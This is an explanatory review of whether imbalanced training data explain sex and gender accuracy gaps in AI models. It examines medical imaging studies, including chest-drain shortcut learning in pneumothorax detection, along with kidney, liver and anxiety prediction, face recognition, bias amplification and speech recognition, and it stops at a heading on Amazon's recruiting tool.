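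Petersen, Feragen and colleagues (2022), in *Feature robustness and sex differences in medical imaging*, compared two ways of detecting Alzheimer's disease. The first was a simple statistical model that used a patient's age and three brain volumes, including that of the hippocampus, which is important for memory. The second was a neural network that used the whole brain scan. They trained both on groups of 379 people that were 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% women.

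The proportion of women in the training data had no significant effect on the simple model, even when the data contained no women. The simple model was also the more accurate of the two. These results fit the idea that expert-chosen measurements keep a model from learning features that work for only one sex.

The neural network tended to do better for both women and men as the share of women rose, even though men's share fell. Petersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may diagnose Alzheimer's in women when there is less visible damage to the brain, which would make women's scans more instructive examples. The trend was statistically significant only when the model predicted which patients with mild memory problems would go on to develop Alzheimer's, a harder task for which it had not been trained.

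### A COVID-19 study that could not detect a gap

Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues concluded that the balance of women and men did not bias their system for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays. They tested 11 mixtures in steps of ten percentage points, and average accuracy stayed between 97.0% and 98.9%. But they reported only pooled results, which can hide a difference in accuracy between women and men, so their study cannot support a conclusion about accuracy for women.

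They also varied the mix of women and men only among patients with COVID-19. The comparison images, of people with other kinds of pneumonia or no lung disease, were always half women and half men. All the COVID-19 images came from a Spanish hospital group and all the comparison images from an American dataset, so a model might have reached high accuracy partly by recognising where an image came from. That cue would work equally well for both sexes and could hide any effect of the imbalance.

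### Heart disease: two datasets, two results

Straw, Rees and Nachev (2024), in *Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction*, tested balancing as a remedy. They rebuilt published models for two public datasets. One model predicted which patients with heart failure would die, and the other detected coronary artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the heart. Both original models missed more women than men.

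To balance the data, the researchers used a technique called SMOTE, which creates artificial patients. It takes the record of a real woman and that of another, similar woman, and generates a new record partway between them. The averages below come from 100 runs in which the models used all the available information about each patient:

| | Heart failure, original data | Heart failure, balanced | Coronary disease, original data | Coronary disease, balanced |
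|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for everyone | 84.24% | 76.00% | 85.72% | 87.65% |
| False negative rate, women | 35.98% | 85.25% | 24.86% | 4.79% |
| False negative rate, men | 28.45% | 67.43% | 13.19% | 12.48% |

In the coronary data, balancing removed most of the missed diagnoses among women and did not harm men. In the heart failure data, it made the model much worse at identifying the women who died. The model missed 85% of them, though overall accuracy fell by only about 8 percentage points. Accuracy obscures this failure because about two thirds of the patients survived, so a model can be right fairly often by predicting survival for nearly everyone.

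The abstract nevertheless says that the remedies "were unable to address the inequities present". That is fair for the heart failure data, where the gap in false negative rates grew from 7.5 to 17.8 percentage points. In the coronary data, the gap reversed, from 11.7 points against women to 7.7 points against men. Balancing did not make error rates equal in either dataset, but in the coronary data it reduced missed diagnoses among women without making results worse for men.

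Neither result is very reliable. The heart failure dataset has 299 patients, including 105 women, of whom only 34 died. A test set with 30% of the patients would contain about ten of those 34, so one more missed death would change the false negative rate for women by about ten percentage points. Between runs on the original data, that rate had a standard deviation of 16.7 points. The coronary dataset is larger, with 522 patients in the original training set, but the standard deviation for women was still 11.4 points before balancing.

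The test sets also seem to have changed. In the balanced heart failure runs, accuracy was 78.39% for women and 73.61% for men. Overall accuracy, 76.00%, is exactly halfway between these figures, as expected if half of the people tested were women. The same is true of the coronary data, to within rounding. Only 35% of the real heart failure patients were women, and Straw and colleagues did not balance the data by removing men, so the test sets probably included artificial women. An artificial woman who resembles two real women in the training data may be unusually easy to classify, so the fall from 24.86% to 4.79% could overstate the benefit for real patients.

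The heart failure model's sharp drop in performance is also hard to attribute to the balance of the sexes. The balanced training set contained about as many men as the original, yet the false negative rate for men more than doubled. Straw and colleagues suggest that the signs of disease in women and men conflict, so mixing them in equal numbers makes the model less accurate. But a model trained only on men, which avoids this conflict, still missed 65% of the men who died. The researchers attribute the poor results of single-sex training to the smaller number of patients. Some other effect of the resampling procedure may also have contributed.

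### When balancing helps and when it costs accuracy

Developers can balance a dataset by collecting records from more women, which adds information, or by discarding records from men, which loses it. They can also create artificial records of women, but as Straw and colleagues point out, these only increase the weight the model gives to the women already in the data.

How much accuracy a model loses when records are discarded depends on how many remain. If a hospital has records on 900 men and 100 women, balancing them by removing men would leave 200 people. Elleaume and colleagues found that their brain models improved rapidly up to about 50 people, had made more than 90% of their total gains by 200, and hardly improved after 300. A model like theirs would lose little accuracy if its data were cut from 1,000 people to 200, but a lot if they were cut from 200 to 40. A neural network that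 learns from whole images may need far more examples before its accuracy levels off.

*Sex-specific machine learning classification models improve outcome prediction for abdominal aortic aneurysms* (Kerr, Sen and colleagues, 2025) uses scans from 378 men and 159 women to predict which abdominal aortic aneurysms, bulges in the body's main artery, would burst or need repair. Using a smaller dataset with equal numbers of women and men with aneurysms of similar diameter improved predictions for women and did not worsen them for men. However, only a fifth of the patients were set aside for testing, including roughly 32 women, of whom about seven had an aneurysm that burst or needed repair.

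Kerr and colleagues also trained separate models for women and men. Across five random divisions of the data, the average AUC for women was 0.80 with a model trained on everyone and 0.87 with a model trained only on women. For men, the average rose from 0.72 with the combined model to 0.82 with a model trained only on men. Men made up 70% of the combined data, so being in the minority cannot explain why the combined model performed worse for them than the men-only model. A better explanation may be what Suresh and Guttag call aggregation bias, in which a single model is used for groups whose data should be handled differently.

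Some comparisons between models trained on women and models trained on everyone are misleading. In *Gender Medicine in Computed Tomography Radiomics Analysis to Predict Disease Progression*, a study of patients with bowel cancer, a model trained on women had an AUC of 80.5%, compared with 64.8% for a model trained on everyone. But the second figure appears to describe accuracy for all patients, not just women. The disease may be easier to predict in women, in which case the combined model might also have been more accurate for women than for men.

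### The share of women or the number of women?

Most of these experiments keep the total number of patients fixed, so the share of women and the number of women change together. When Larrazabal and colleagues reduced women from 50% to 25% of the NIH training images, they also reduced the number of images of women from about 24,000 to 12,000. Accuracy for women may have fallen because women were outnumbered or because there were too few of them. Removing men from the training data could help in the first case but not in the second.

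Keeping the same women and adding men can help separate the effect of the number of patients from that of the share of women. The liver cancer study comes close to this, because Li and colleagues trained one model on women and another on both sexes. Adding men reduced women's share of the data but raised the AUC for women, whichever part of the medical history the researchers hid. With two years hidden, it rose from 0.927 to 0.960. This suggests that the number of patients mattered more than the share of women, and that much of what the model learned from men also applied to women. In the aneurysm study, however, adding men lowered the AUC for women from 0.87 to 0.80. Developers cannot assume that either result will hold for a new disease, but they can run the same comparison on their own data before discarding any records.

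## Why do gaps between male and female patients remain when the data are balanced?

Even when a dataset contains equal numbers of women and men, a model can learn from other differences between them and become less accurate for one sex. For example, one sex may have received more treatment before the scan or may have less accurate diagnoses on record. The best-documented case is the detection of collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, where researchers tested and rejected several explanations for a gap before finding one that fits.

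### A gap that changed direction

Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, tested whether breast tissue makes women's X-rays harder to read by leaving the lungs underexposed. They used NIH and CheXpert, the same datasets as Larrazabal and colleagues, and trained models on training sets of equal size with 0%, 50% or 100% women. Every test set was half women. Some patients had dozens of X-rays, and one had 184, so they used one image per patient to keep a few people from dominating the results.

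For pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), the models trained and tested on NIH were more accurate for men at every sex ratio, even when the training data contained no men. On CheXpert, the models were more accurate for women at every ratio.

If imbalance were the only cause, models would be more accurate for each sex when it made up most of the training data. The share of women did affect accuracy, strongly for some diseases, so imbalance is one cause among others. The reversal between datasets is also evidence against biology as the main cause, because a difference in anatomy should favour the same sex in both.

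To test the effect of breast tissue, Weng and colleagues cropped out the lower two fifths of every image, leaving only the part above the breasts. Accuracy fell slightly for both sexes and the gap remained. Breast shadows are therefore unlikely to be the main cause, but the test is crude because cropping also removes the lower part of the lungs.

Finally, Weng and colleagues trained pneumothorax models on either the NIH or the CheXpert dataset, with equal numbers of women and men, and tested them on the other. Large gaps appeared only on the NIH test images, even when the models were trained on CheXpert, so a fault confined to the NIH training data cannot explain them. Something about the NIH test images or their labels made pneumothorax easier to detect in men, but the researchers could not identify it.

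### Chest drains and shortcut learning

In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) found a likely explanation. They sorted X-rays into groups that the model processed in similar ways, then compared the groups on which it did best and worst. This led them to chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to let out the trapped air. The model gave higher pneumothorax scores to images with a drain, whether or not the patient had a collapsed lung. This was true for both sexes and in both datasets.

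Shortcut learning is a model's reliance on a feature that accompanies the answer in the training data but is not the thing to be detected. Here it probably works as follows:

1. A doctor diagnoses a collapsed lung and inserts a drain.
2. The hospital takes more X-rays during treatment. These enter the dataset with the label "pneumothorax", and many of them show the drain.
3. During training, the model comes to rely on whatever predicts the label. A drain is often easier to detect than the faint edge of a collapsed lung.
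4. The finished model gives lower scores to patients without a drain, including those whose collapsed lung nobody has treated yet.
5. If drains are more common in one sex, the model makes different errors for women and men.

Adding women to the training data changes none of these steps. Olesen and colleagues used existing drain labels for 3,543 NIH images with pneumothorax and 972 CheXpert images with and without it:

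| | Men with a drain | Women with a drain |
|---|---|---|
| NIH, pneumothorax | 49.5% | 42.8% |
| CheXpert, pneumothorax | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| CheXpert, no pneumothorax | 23.0% | 14.7% |

If a model relied only on drains, these rates could produce the reversal. In NIH, it would detect 49.5% of men with pneumothorax and 42.8% of women, so it would miss a larger share of women. In CheXpert, it would detect about half of the cases in both sexes but raise false alarms for 23.0% of men and 14.7% of women without pneumothorax. Its AUC there would be about 0.64 for men and 0.68 for women. Both gaps are in the same direction as those Weng and colleagues found. Relying on drains could also explain why models trained on CheXpert performed better for men on the NIH images, since the gap depends on which patients in the test data have drains.

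Olesen and colleagues tested this explanation on CheXpert. The AUC differed significantly between the sexes when the test images had their natural drain rates (p < 0.001), but not when the researchers made drains equally common in women and men (p > 0.1). They concluded that the shortcut causes a large part of the gap.

This is good evidence, with some limits. The researchers equalised drains only in the test images, so the models still relied on them. The result does not show that a model trained to ignore drains would be equally accurate for both sexes. A non-significant difference across ten repetitions does not prove that the gap is zero. The NIH dataset had no drain labels for patients without pneumothorax, so the researchers could not run the same check on it.

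Olesen and colleagues note that the groups of images on which the model did best and worst also differed in the patients' other illnesses, which could explain part of the gap. They add that many of the drain labels came from people without medical training, and that some labellers had discarded images on which they disagreed, so the remaining images may be unrepresentative. Drain rates for NIH also differed significantly between labelling projects, which makes the 6.7-point difference between men and women there less certain.

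Olesen and colleagues found a possible second shortcut for atelectasis, in which part of a lung loses its air. They labelled 100 images from each of four groups for heart monitor wires. Among patients with atelectasis, wires appeared in 99% of the images on which the model did best and 50% of those on which it did worst. Among patients without it, the figures were 10% and 95%. The model apparently uses wires as a sign of the disease, but the researchers did not test whether this causes a gap between women and men.

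Newer types of model have the same problem. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) evaluates models that learn from images and text together, and all of them detected pneumothorax better when a drain was present.

### How common are these gaps?

Gaps like the one for pneumothorax appear in particular diseases and datasets, and an average over many diseases can hide them. The average AUC of a model called *CLARiTy* (2025) differed by only 0.001 to 0.003 between the sexes on the NIH test images.

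In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) found a significant sex difference in AUC in only one of five chest X-ray datasets, PadChest from Spain, and there in only 8 of 54 models. Seven of those eight models detect an enlarged heart, and all seven were more accurate for women. But the tests could miss small differences. The average sex difference across hospitals typically had to exceed about 0.035 to reach significance, even before correction for multiple testing.

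*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports the opposite pattern, with better results for men in all three datasets examined. The gap was largest in CheXpert, where the AUC was 0.853 for men and 0.798 for women. The paper links this gap to the larger share of men in the data (65.6%), but the link is only a correlation, and in the experiments by Weng and colleagues the majority sex often did not have the higher accuracy.

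### Label bias

A model can also learn from wrong labels. Software produced the disease labels in NIH and CheXpert by searching radiologists' reports for the names of diseases. If a patient with pneumonia has a second X-ray and the radiologist writes "no change from previous", the software may record "no finding", although the patient is still ill. If the image is in the training set, it trains the model to treat signs of pneumonia as normal. If it is in the test set, a correct diagnosis counts as a false alarm.

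Labeling mistakes become label bias when they affect one sex more than the other or skew the labels in different directions for men and women. For instance, if men had more follow-up X-rays, more of their illnesses could be labeled "no finding".

Weng and colleagues report indirect evidence that many "no finding" labels are wrong. When a patient had several X-rays, they preferred one with a disease label. Models trained and tested on these images were considerably more accurate than models that used a randomly chosen image from each patient, especially on the NIH dataset. However, preferring images with a disease label also gives the model more examples of the disease, which may itself improve accuracy. The researchers also did not compare label error rates between women and men, so their results don't show whether the labels are biased by sex.

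Label bias can hide a gap as well as cause one. Suppose 100 men and 100 women have a disease, and doctors diagnose 90 of the men but only 70 of the women. A model that identifies exactly the diagnosed patients would have a false negative rate of zero for both sexes when compared with the records, but it would actually miss 10% of the men and 30% of the women. The difference would show up only with more accurate labels, such as those from a second test or a new reading by experts.

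### Equal numbers but unequal disease rates

A model may also use sex itself as a shortcut. In *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models for photoacoustic tomography*, Knopp, Bender and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to detect peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries in the limbs, from photoacoustic images of the calf. Photoacoustic imaging combines light and ultrasound to show blood and oxygen in tissue. A separate network could tell a person's sex from the same images with an AUC of 0.75, so the images contained the information needed for the shortcut.

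Every training set had 24 women and 24 men, and half of these 48 people were ill. Only the number of ill people of each sex changed between sets. In the balanced version, half of each sex was ill. In the most extreme version, all the men were ill and all the women were healthy, so a model could get every training example right by recognising the person's sex.

Models trained on the extreme version did well on test data with the same pattern, but their AUC fell by 0.21 when half the men and half the women in the test data were ill. Models trained on the balanced version performed about equally well on all the test sets. The bias towards missing the disease in women also tended to grow with the imbalance in disease rates.

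Knopp and colleagues changed one factor and held the numbers of women and men fixed, so their study is direct evidence that equal numbers are not enough to remove the gap. The estimates are imprecise because the study had only 147 participants, with 24 in each test set for the AUC comparison. The study also did not control for age or other illnesses.

Real datasets have milder versions of this imbalance. In PadChest, signs of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease, appear in 21.8% of men's images and 6.8% of women's. *Hybrid Vision Transformer-GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026) warns that a model could learn from this that "male implies COPD". Some of the difference may be real, in which case a patient's sex is useful information. But a model that relies on sex instead of signs in the lungs may overlook women who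 have the disease.

### Anxiety in children's medical records

The written records of male and female patients can differ in where the patients received care and how staff described them. Ive, Bondaronek and colleagues (2025), in *A Data-Centric Approach to Detecting and Mitigating Demographic Bias*, trained language models on notes from a children's hospital in Cincinnati to predict which patients would be diagnosed with anxiety. They built a separate model for each of five ages between 5 and 15 and matched every patient with anxiety to a patient of the same age and sex without it, so half of the girls and half of the boys had anxiety.

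The model's false negative rate was on average nine percentage points higher for girls than for boys. A shortage of girls in the training data cannot explain this gap. At age 15, girls made up 69% of the training data, yet the model missed 55% of girls with anxiety, compared with 42% of boys with anxiety.

Ive and colleagues suggest that the content of the notes causes the remaining gap. Boys' notes were about 500 words longer on average and often came from specialist departments such as neurology, while girls' notes came mostly from general, developmental and behavioural paediatrics. But length does not fully explain the gap, which was as large at age 15 as at any other age, even though boys' notes were only 27 words longer. The models also read only the first part of a long record, and they received nearly the same amount of text for both sexes.

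The researchers then removed the 20% of sentences with the least distinctive information and retrained the models. The average gap shrank by 27%. Replacing names and pronouns with neutral words did not help by itself, so gendered words were probably not the main cause.

The average conceals mixed results:

| Age | Boys missed, original | Girls missed, original | Boys missed, filtered | Girls missed, filtered |
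|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24% | 37% | 34% | 36% |
| 8 | 58% | 62% | 42% | 42% |
| 10 | 28% | 36% | 27% | 41% |
| 12 | 28% | 36% | 39% | 48% |
| 15 | 42% | 55% | 36% | 43% |

At age 5, the gap nearly closed because the model became worse for boys, while it barely improved for girls. At age 15, the model missed fewer patients of both sexes. At ages 10 and 12, the gap grew. All the models were weak to begin with, averaging 61% accuracy when guessing would give 50%. The experiment shows that the text affects the gap, but not which difference in the text matters.

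### A kidney model trained on veterans

In 2019, the AI company DeepMind published a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours in advance. DeepMind had trained it on the records of more than 700,000 American veterans, 94% of them men. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of an acute kidney injury prediction model across health systems*, built a similar model from 278,813 veterans' hospital stays and also tested it on patients at the University of Michigan, about half of whom were women.

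The model consisted of 160 decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the patient. To correct the shortage of women, the researchers continued the training on Michigan patients, which added ten trees. The AUCs for the most severe injuries were:

| | Veterans, women | Veterans, men | Michigan, women | Michigan, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.711 | 0.839 | 0.763 | 0.827 |
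| Updated model | 0.691 | 0.828 | 0.855 | 0.886 |

The update left a gap in both populations. At Michigan, it cut the gap from 0.064 to 0.030 and improved predictions for both sexes. Among veterans, the gap rose from 0.128 to 0.138. Results also depended on the severity of the injury. At Michigan, even the original model was about as accurate for women as for men at predicting any kidney injury.

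Cao and colleagues then tested whether the model performed poorly for female veterans because they differed from other female patients. They selected Michigan women who resembled female veterans in age, race, and rates of kidney disease and heart failure. The updated model had an AUC of 0.856 for these women, almost the same as for all Michigan women, so those four characteristics do not explain the poor results. The researchers suspect that women and men receive different care in veterans' hospitals, but they did not identify the difference.

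The evidence does not rule out low sample size as an explanation, although *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works, but not without some tweaking*, the University of Michigan's news article about the study, dismisses it. Adding women from Michigan is not the same as adding female veterans, particularly if the two groups receive different care. A model trained on many more female veterans might have closed the gap.

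The claim that the update made matters worse for female veterans is even weaker. Only 94 women in the veterans' data developed a severe injury in hospital, and a fifth of the patients were in the test set, so the result probably depends on about 20 such women. The 95% confidence interval for the updated model's AUC in female veterans runs from 0.632 to 0.750, so a change of 0.02 is uninformative. The study does provide reasonable evidence that a gap remained, because the interval for men starts at 0.818.

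### Could the cause be biological?

Biology is a plausible alternative explanation when a disease affects women and men differently. *Sex bias in prediction and diagnosis of cardiac surgery associated acute kidney injury* (2024) cites a meta-analysis of 28 studies with nearly 7 million patients, which found that men developed kidney injury in hospital more often than women, excluding cases after heart surgery. Animal experiments suggest that testosterone is a cause. But international guidelines in 2012 listed female sex as a risk factor, so researchers have not agreed on which sex is at greater risk.

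A difference in risk also does not imply a difference in accuracy. If severe kidney injury were inherently harder to predict in women, other models should have the same problem. The intensive care model in *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time Using Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026) had an AUC of about 0.82 to 0.84 in both sexes. *An empirical study on KDIGO-defined acute kidney injury prediction in the intensive care unit* (2024) reports that models trained on one sex worked on the other, once the researchers had corrected for how common the injury was in each. Intensive care patients differ from other patients, and these models did not predict exactly the same outcome as the veterans' model. Still, these results and the small remaining gap at Michigan make biology an unlikely explanation for most of the gap among veterans.

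The evidence for a biological cause is stronger in liver disease. The Indian Liver Patient Dataset contains blood test results and other details for 441 men and 142 women. Researchers used it to rebuild four published types of model and found that all four missed the disease in a larger share of women than men. For two of them, the gap in false negative rates exceeded 20 percentage points.

The researchers balanced the data by creating artificial records, as Straw and colleagues did for heart disease. Overall accuracy rose for all four types of model. But when the models used only the five most informative variables, they still missed a larger share of women than men. The gap was 10 to 23 percentage points, compared with 18 to 21 without balancing.

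The gaps may remain because liver damage changes some blood test results less in women. A model that applies the same cutoff to everyone would then miss more women, however many were in its training data. The remedy would be to let the model interpret a result differently for each sex. However, the experiment cannot distinguish this explanation from two others. The artificial records added no new information about women, so the models may still have had too few real examples. Doctors may also have misdiagnosed some of the women, which would make their labels wrong.

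Ive and colleagues recommend preserving real biological differences in the data, reducing differences that come from how patients receive care, and correcting those that come from wrong diagnoses. A developer who knows only that a model is less accurate for women cannot tell which response is needed.

### How broadly can "biased data" be defined?

The pneumothorax results show that a shortage of women in the training data cannot explain every gap. The claim that sex bias comes from training data therefore holds only if it also covers differences between the sexes in treatment, disease rates, label accuracy and how staff write notes.

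The definition then risks becoming so broad that no experiment could refute the account. A model learns almost everything from data, so nearly any gap will come with some difference in the data. Even real biological differences reach the model this way. If equalising the drains had left the pneumothorax gap unchanged, a supporter of the account could have blamed the labels, then the wires, then something nobody had yet measured.

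Individual versions of the claim can still be tested. If drains explain the gap, it should be possible to tell which sex a model will favour in a given dataset, and the gap should shrink when drains are equally common in both sexes. The suggestion that veterans' hospitals treat women differently is not yet specific enough to test in this way. Researchers would first have to identify the difference in care and then show that removing it from the comparison narrows the gap.

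The match between drains and the gap could also be a coincidence, because Olesen and colleagues settled on drains after studying datasets in which the gap was already known. With enough candidate features, one will match the direction of a gap in two datasets by chance. A stronger test would be to measure drain rates in a third hospital, predict which sex the model will favour, and only then check its accuracy for each sex.

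Even confirming that the data caused a gap doesn't explain why the data were that way. Somebody decided to include X-rays taken after treatment and to train a diagnostic model on them, so the same case could also support the claim that developers were unaware of the problem.

Testing such explanations also requires information that datasets often lack. CheXpert does not record chest drains, so *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) had to train a second model to find them. That model had an AUC of 0.84 on 60 test images, and the study discarded every image for which the model's prediction was uncertain.

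## How much does training data explain in face recognition, speech recognition and hiring?

Outside medicine, the share of women in the training data also affects how well a model works for women, but balancing the data rarely makes it work equally well for women and men. Face recognition models trained on balanced data are usually still more accurate for men. In hiring, the numbers of women and men in the data may matter less than how employers judged them in the past.

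### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial products that classify a face as male or female. The products misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. These figures describe software from 2018, so they are mainly of historical interest.

Buolamwini and Gebru also found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% and 86.2% of two collections of photographs used to test such software, an example of what Suresh and Guttag call evaluation bias. Buolamwini and Gebru did not train models on different data, so they measured a gap in accuracy but did not establish its cause.

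Face recognition, in the strict sense, means deciding whether two photographs show the same person, which the products in this audit did not do. A company's software can do the audited task well and face recognition badly, or the reverse, so the audit's results do not settle how well face recognition works.

### Training face recognition models on different mixtures

In *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?* (2020), Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer tested whether a shortage of women in the training data explains the lower accuracy of face recognition for women. Their models work in three steps:

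1. A neural network turns each photograph into a list of 512 numbers.
2. The software compares two lists and calculates how similar they are.
3. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the software treats the photographs as showing the same person.

The researchers set the threshold so that the software wrongly matched only one in 100,000 pairs of different people. They then measured how many pairs showing the same person it accepted. A low score means the software often fails to recognise someone in a second photograph.

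The researchers made seven training sets from each of two large collections of web photographs, VGGFace2 and MS1MV2. One set was the full collection, and another was balanced by removing men. The other five had the same number of people and the same number of photographs, with women making up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. The researchers trained a model on each set with each of three loss functions, which are formulas for scoring a model's errors during training, for a total of 42 models.

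The models trained on the balanced versions were more accurate for men in 22 of 24 comparisons. In one of the other two, the model was more accurate for women. In the other, a model that had failed altogether scored 0.01% for both sexes.

The most accurate models used MS1MV2 and a loss function called combined margin. Their results on photographs of white people from MORPH, a standard test collection, were:

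| Women in training data | Men's pairs accepted | Women's pairs accepted | Men's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.50% | 94.94% | 4.56 |
| 25% | 99.21% | 96.51% | 2.70 |
| 50% | 99.24% | 97.45% | 1.79 |
| 75% | 98.59% | 97.57% | 1.02 |
| 100% | 90.91% | 97.71% | −6.80 |

Raising the share of women in the training data from 25% to 50% cut the accuracy gap between men and women by about a third without reducing accuracy for men. With this combination of data and loss function, the gap was smallest at 75% women, rather than at equal numbers, in all four groups of test photographs. The paper's abstract gives the opposite result, that a mostly male training set minimises the gap, but the tables and the conclusion support the figure of 75% women.

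The effect was lopsided, as it was for skin lesions. Across all the test photographs, loss functions and collections, training only on men gave the best accuracy for men in 20 of 24 cases, while training only on women gave the best accuracy for women in 6 of 24. Including men in the training data apparently improves accuracy for women more often than including women improves accuracy for men.

Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the researchers report only one model for each mixture. With VGGFace2 and combined margin, for example, men's accuracy on the same MORPH photographs fell from 71% to 67% and then rose to 70% as the share of men increased from 25% to 75%, a pattern that no simple effect of the sex ratio would produce.

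Discarding photographs of men to balance the training data could make face recognition less accurate for both sexes. The best models were trained on about 3.7 million photographs of men with the full collection and 1.9 million with the balanced version. On IJB-B, a harder test with celebrity photographs of varying quality, balancing lowered the share of same-person pairs accepted as matches from 52.4% to 40.0% for men and from 25.7% to 22.3% for women. The gap narrowed because accuracy fell more for men than for women.

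With softmax, an older loss function, the balanced version gave better results for both sexes. Better balance alone cannot explain this, since removing photographs of men should not make a model better at recognising men. Errors in the original collections may have contributed. Albiero and colleagues suspect that VGGFace2 contains many photographs labelled with the wrong person.

### Hair, make-up and face shape

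A face recognition model can fail because two photographs of one person look too different, or because photographs of two people look too similar. *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy* (Albiero, K.S. and colleagues, 2020) found that both problems are worse for women. Photographs of the same woman received lower similarity scores than photographs of the same man, and photographs of different women received higher scores than photographs of different men. The second result fits a report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found more false matches among women across many methods and datasets.

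The researchers looked for differences in the photographs that might explain the gap. It remained when they controlled for make-up, and when they used only neutral expressions, only heads facing straight ahead, or only photographs in which no hair or hat covered the forehead. They also trained new models on equal numbers of women and men. According to Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer's summary, this narrowed the gap but did not remove it.

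*Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) presents this experiment as the first direct test of the widespread assumption that balanced training data would remove most of the accuracy gap between men and women. Other researchers had inferred this because the usual training collections contain more men, but they had not trained a model on balanced data to check.

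Members of the same group later looked for causes in the photographs themselves. *What Should Be Balanced in a "Balanced" Face Recognition Dataset?* (2023) cites two of these follow-up papers. One attributes the gap to hairstyles, make-up and face shape, and the other to hair. Each factor could plausibly make women's faces harder to match. Long hair can cover the sides of a face, which the earlier check of the forehead would have missed, and leave less of the face to compare. Make-up that changes from day to day can make two photographs of one woman less alike. If women's faces vary less in shape than men's, the software will rate two different women as more similar.

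Hairstyle and make-up are matters of gender more than of sex, so an accuracy gap that depends on them could differ between countries or decades. They also affect the photographs people run the software on, so a developer could train on equal numbers of women and men and still find that a woman whose hair covers half her face is harder to recognise.

### Bias amplification

A model can also exaggerate a link between gender and some other feature of its training data, which researchers call bias amplification. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from imSitu, a collection of photographs labelled with what people are doing. Women appear as the cook twice as often as men in the data, but a trained model predicted cooking for women three times as often as for men.

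Suppose that 300 photographs show someone cooking, 200 of them women (67%) and 100 of them men. If the model also labels 300 photographs as cooking, but 225 show women (75%) and 75 show men, its output is more skewed than the data. The model has labeled some women as cooking when they were doing something else, and has failed to label some men who were cooking.

If a model only copies and exaggerates the ratio of women to men in its training data, balancing the data should remove such a skew. Wang and colleagues tested this on imSitu and on COCO, a collection of photographs labelled with the objects in them. They removed photographs until each label occurred about equally often with women and men, then trained new models on the rest.

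To measure amplification, they trained a second program to guess a person's gender from the labels alone, without seeing the photograph. If "plate" occurs more often with women, for instance, the label gives a clue. They then had a similar program guess gender from the first model's outputs. Since a model makes mistakes, which blur such clues, they added random errors to the true labels until these were as inaccurate as the model. Amplification is the difference between the two success rates:

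amplification = gender guessed correctly from the model's outputs − gender guessed correctly from equally inaccurate labels

Guessing at random would be right 50% of the time. The results for models that did not have to predict gender were:

| | Training photographs | Correct from labels | Correct from outputs | Amplification (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 22,826 | 60.5% | 70.5% | 9.9 |
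| COCO, balanced | 6,156 | 52.9% | 63.2% | 10.4 |
| imSitu, original | 24,301 | 56.5% | 76.9% | 20.5 |
| imSitu, balanced | 14,684 | 53.2% | 74.8% | 21.6 |

Balancing barely changed amplification in either collection. It made gender harder to guess from the COCO model's outputs, by about seven points, but also harder to guess from the labels, by a similar amount. It also made the models less accurate, because they had fewer photographs to learn from.

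The likely reason is that people can only balance a dataset on features they have labelled. Suppose children often appear in photographs of cooking, and appear with women more often than with men across the whole collection. Even if half of the cooks are men, a model may learn to associate children with cooking. It will then predict cooking too often for women who are with children. The X-ray models relied on chest drains in a similar way.

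The size of the amplification is less certain than its persistence. The guessing program used numerical scores from the model but only yes-or-no labels from the data. Scores can contain more clues to gender than labels, which could make the amplification look larger than it is. This affects the comparison between original and balanced data less, because both used the same method. A clue to gender is also not necessarily harmful, since it does not show which people the model labels wrongly.

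Wang and colleagues had more success by changing the training method. They penalised the model whenever another network could work out a person's gender from the model's internal representation of the photograph. This reduced amplification by 53% to 67% and lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 2.2 points.

### Speech recognition

Speech recognition software turns speech into text. The usual measure of its mistakes is the word error rate, which is the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken.

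Garnerin, Rossato and Besacier (2019) studied four collections of French television and radio recordings in *Gender Representation in French Broadcast Corpora and Its Impact on ASR Performance*. A review, *Hey ASR System! Why Aren't You More Inclusive?* (2022), reports that women were 33.6% of the speakers in this study and had 22.6% of the speaking time. The average word error rate was 42.9% for women and 34.3% for men.

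Both the study and the review attribute the gap to the shortage of recordings of women. That is plausible, but Garnerin and colleagues tested one system and did not vary the share of women in its training data. The women and men also had different roles. Women were especially scarce among the anchors, and the gap could disappear for people used to speaking in the media, provided there was enough data. Experienced broadcasters probably speak more clearly and in quieter surroundings than people interviewed in the street, so part of the gap could come from the different jobs women and men have in broadcasting.

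*Twists, Humps, and Pebbles* (Attanasio and colleagues, 2024) found that multilingual speech recognition models recognise women's speech more accurately in some languages and men's in others. If women's voices were inherently harder to recognise, for example because of their higher pitch, the models should do better on men's speech in every language. A shortage of recordings of women could still be a cause, because the share of women in the recordings may also differ between languages.

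It is hard to change the share of women in training data without changing other things too. LibriSpeech is a popular collection of recordings of people reading books aloud. Its makers describe it as balanced by gender, but each speaker reads particular books in a particular voice, so replacing men with women would also change the vocabulary and the range of pitch. *Exploring Gender Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Technology* (2025) therefore treats gender, content and pitch as three separate factors in the training data.

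### The Amazon recruiting tool

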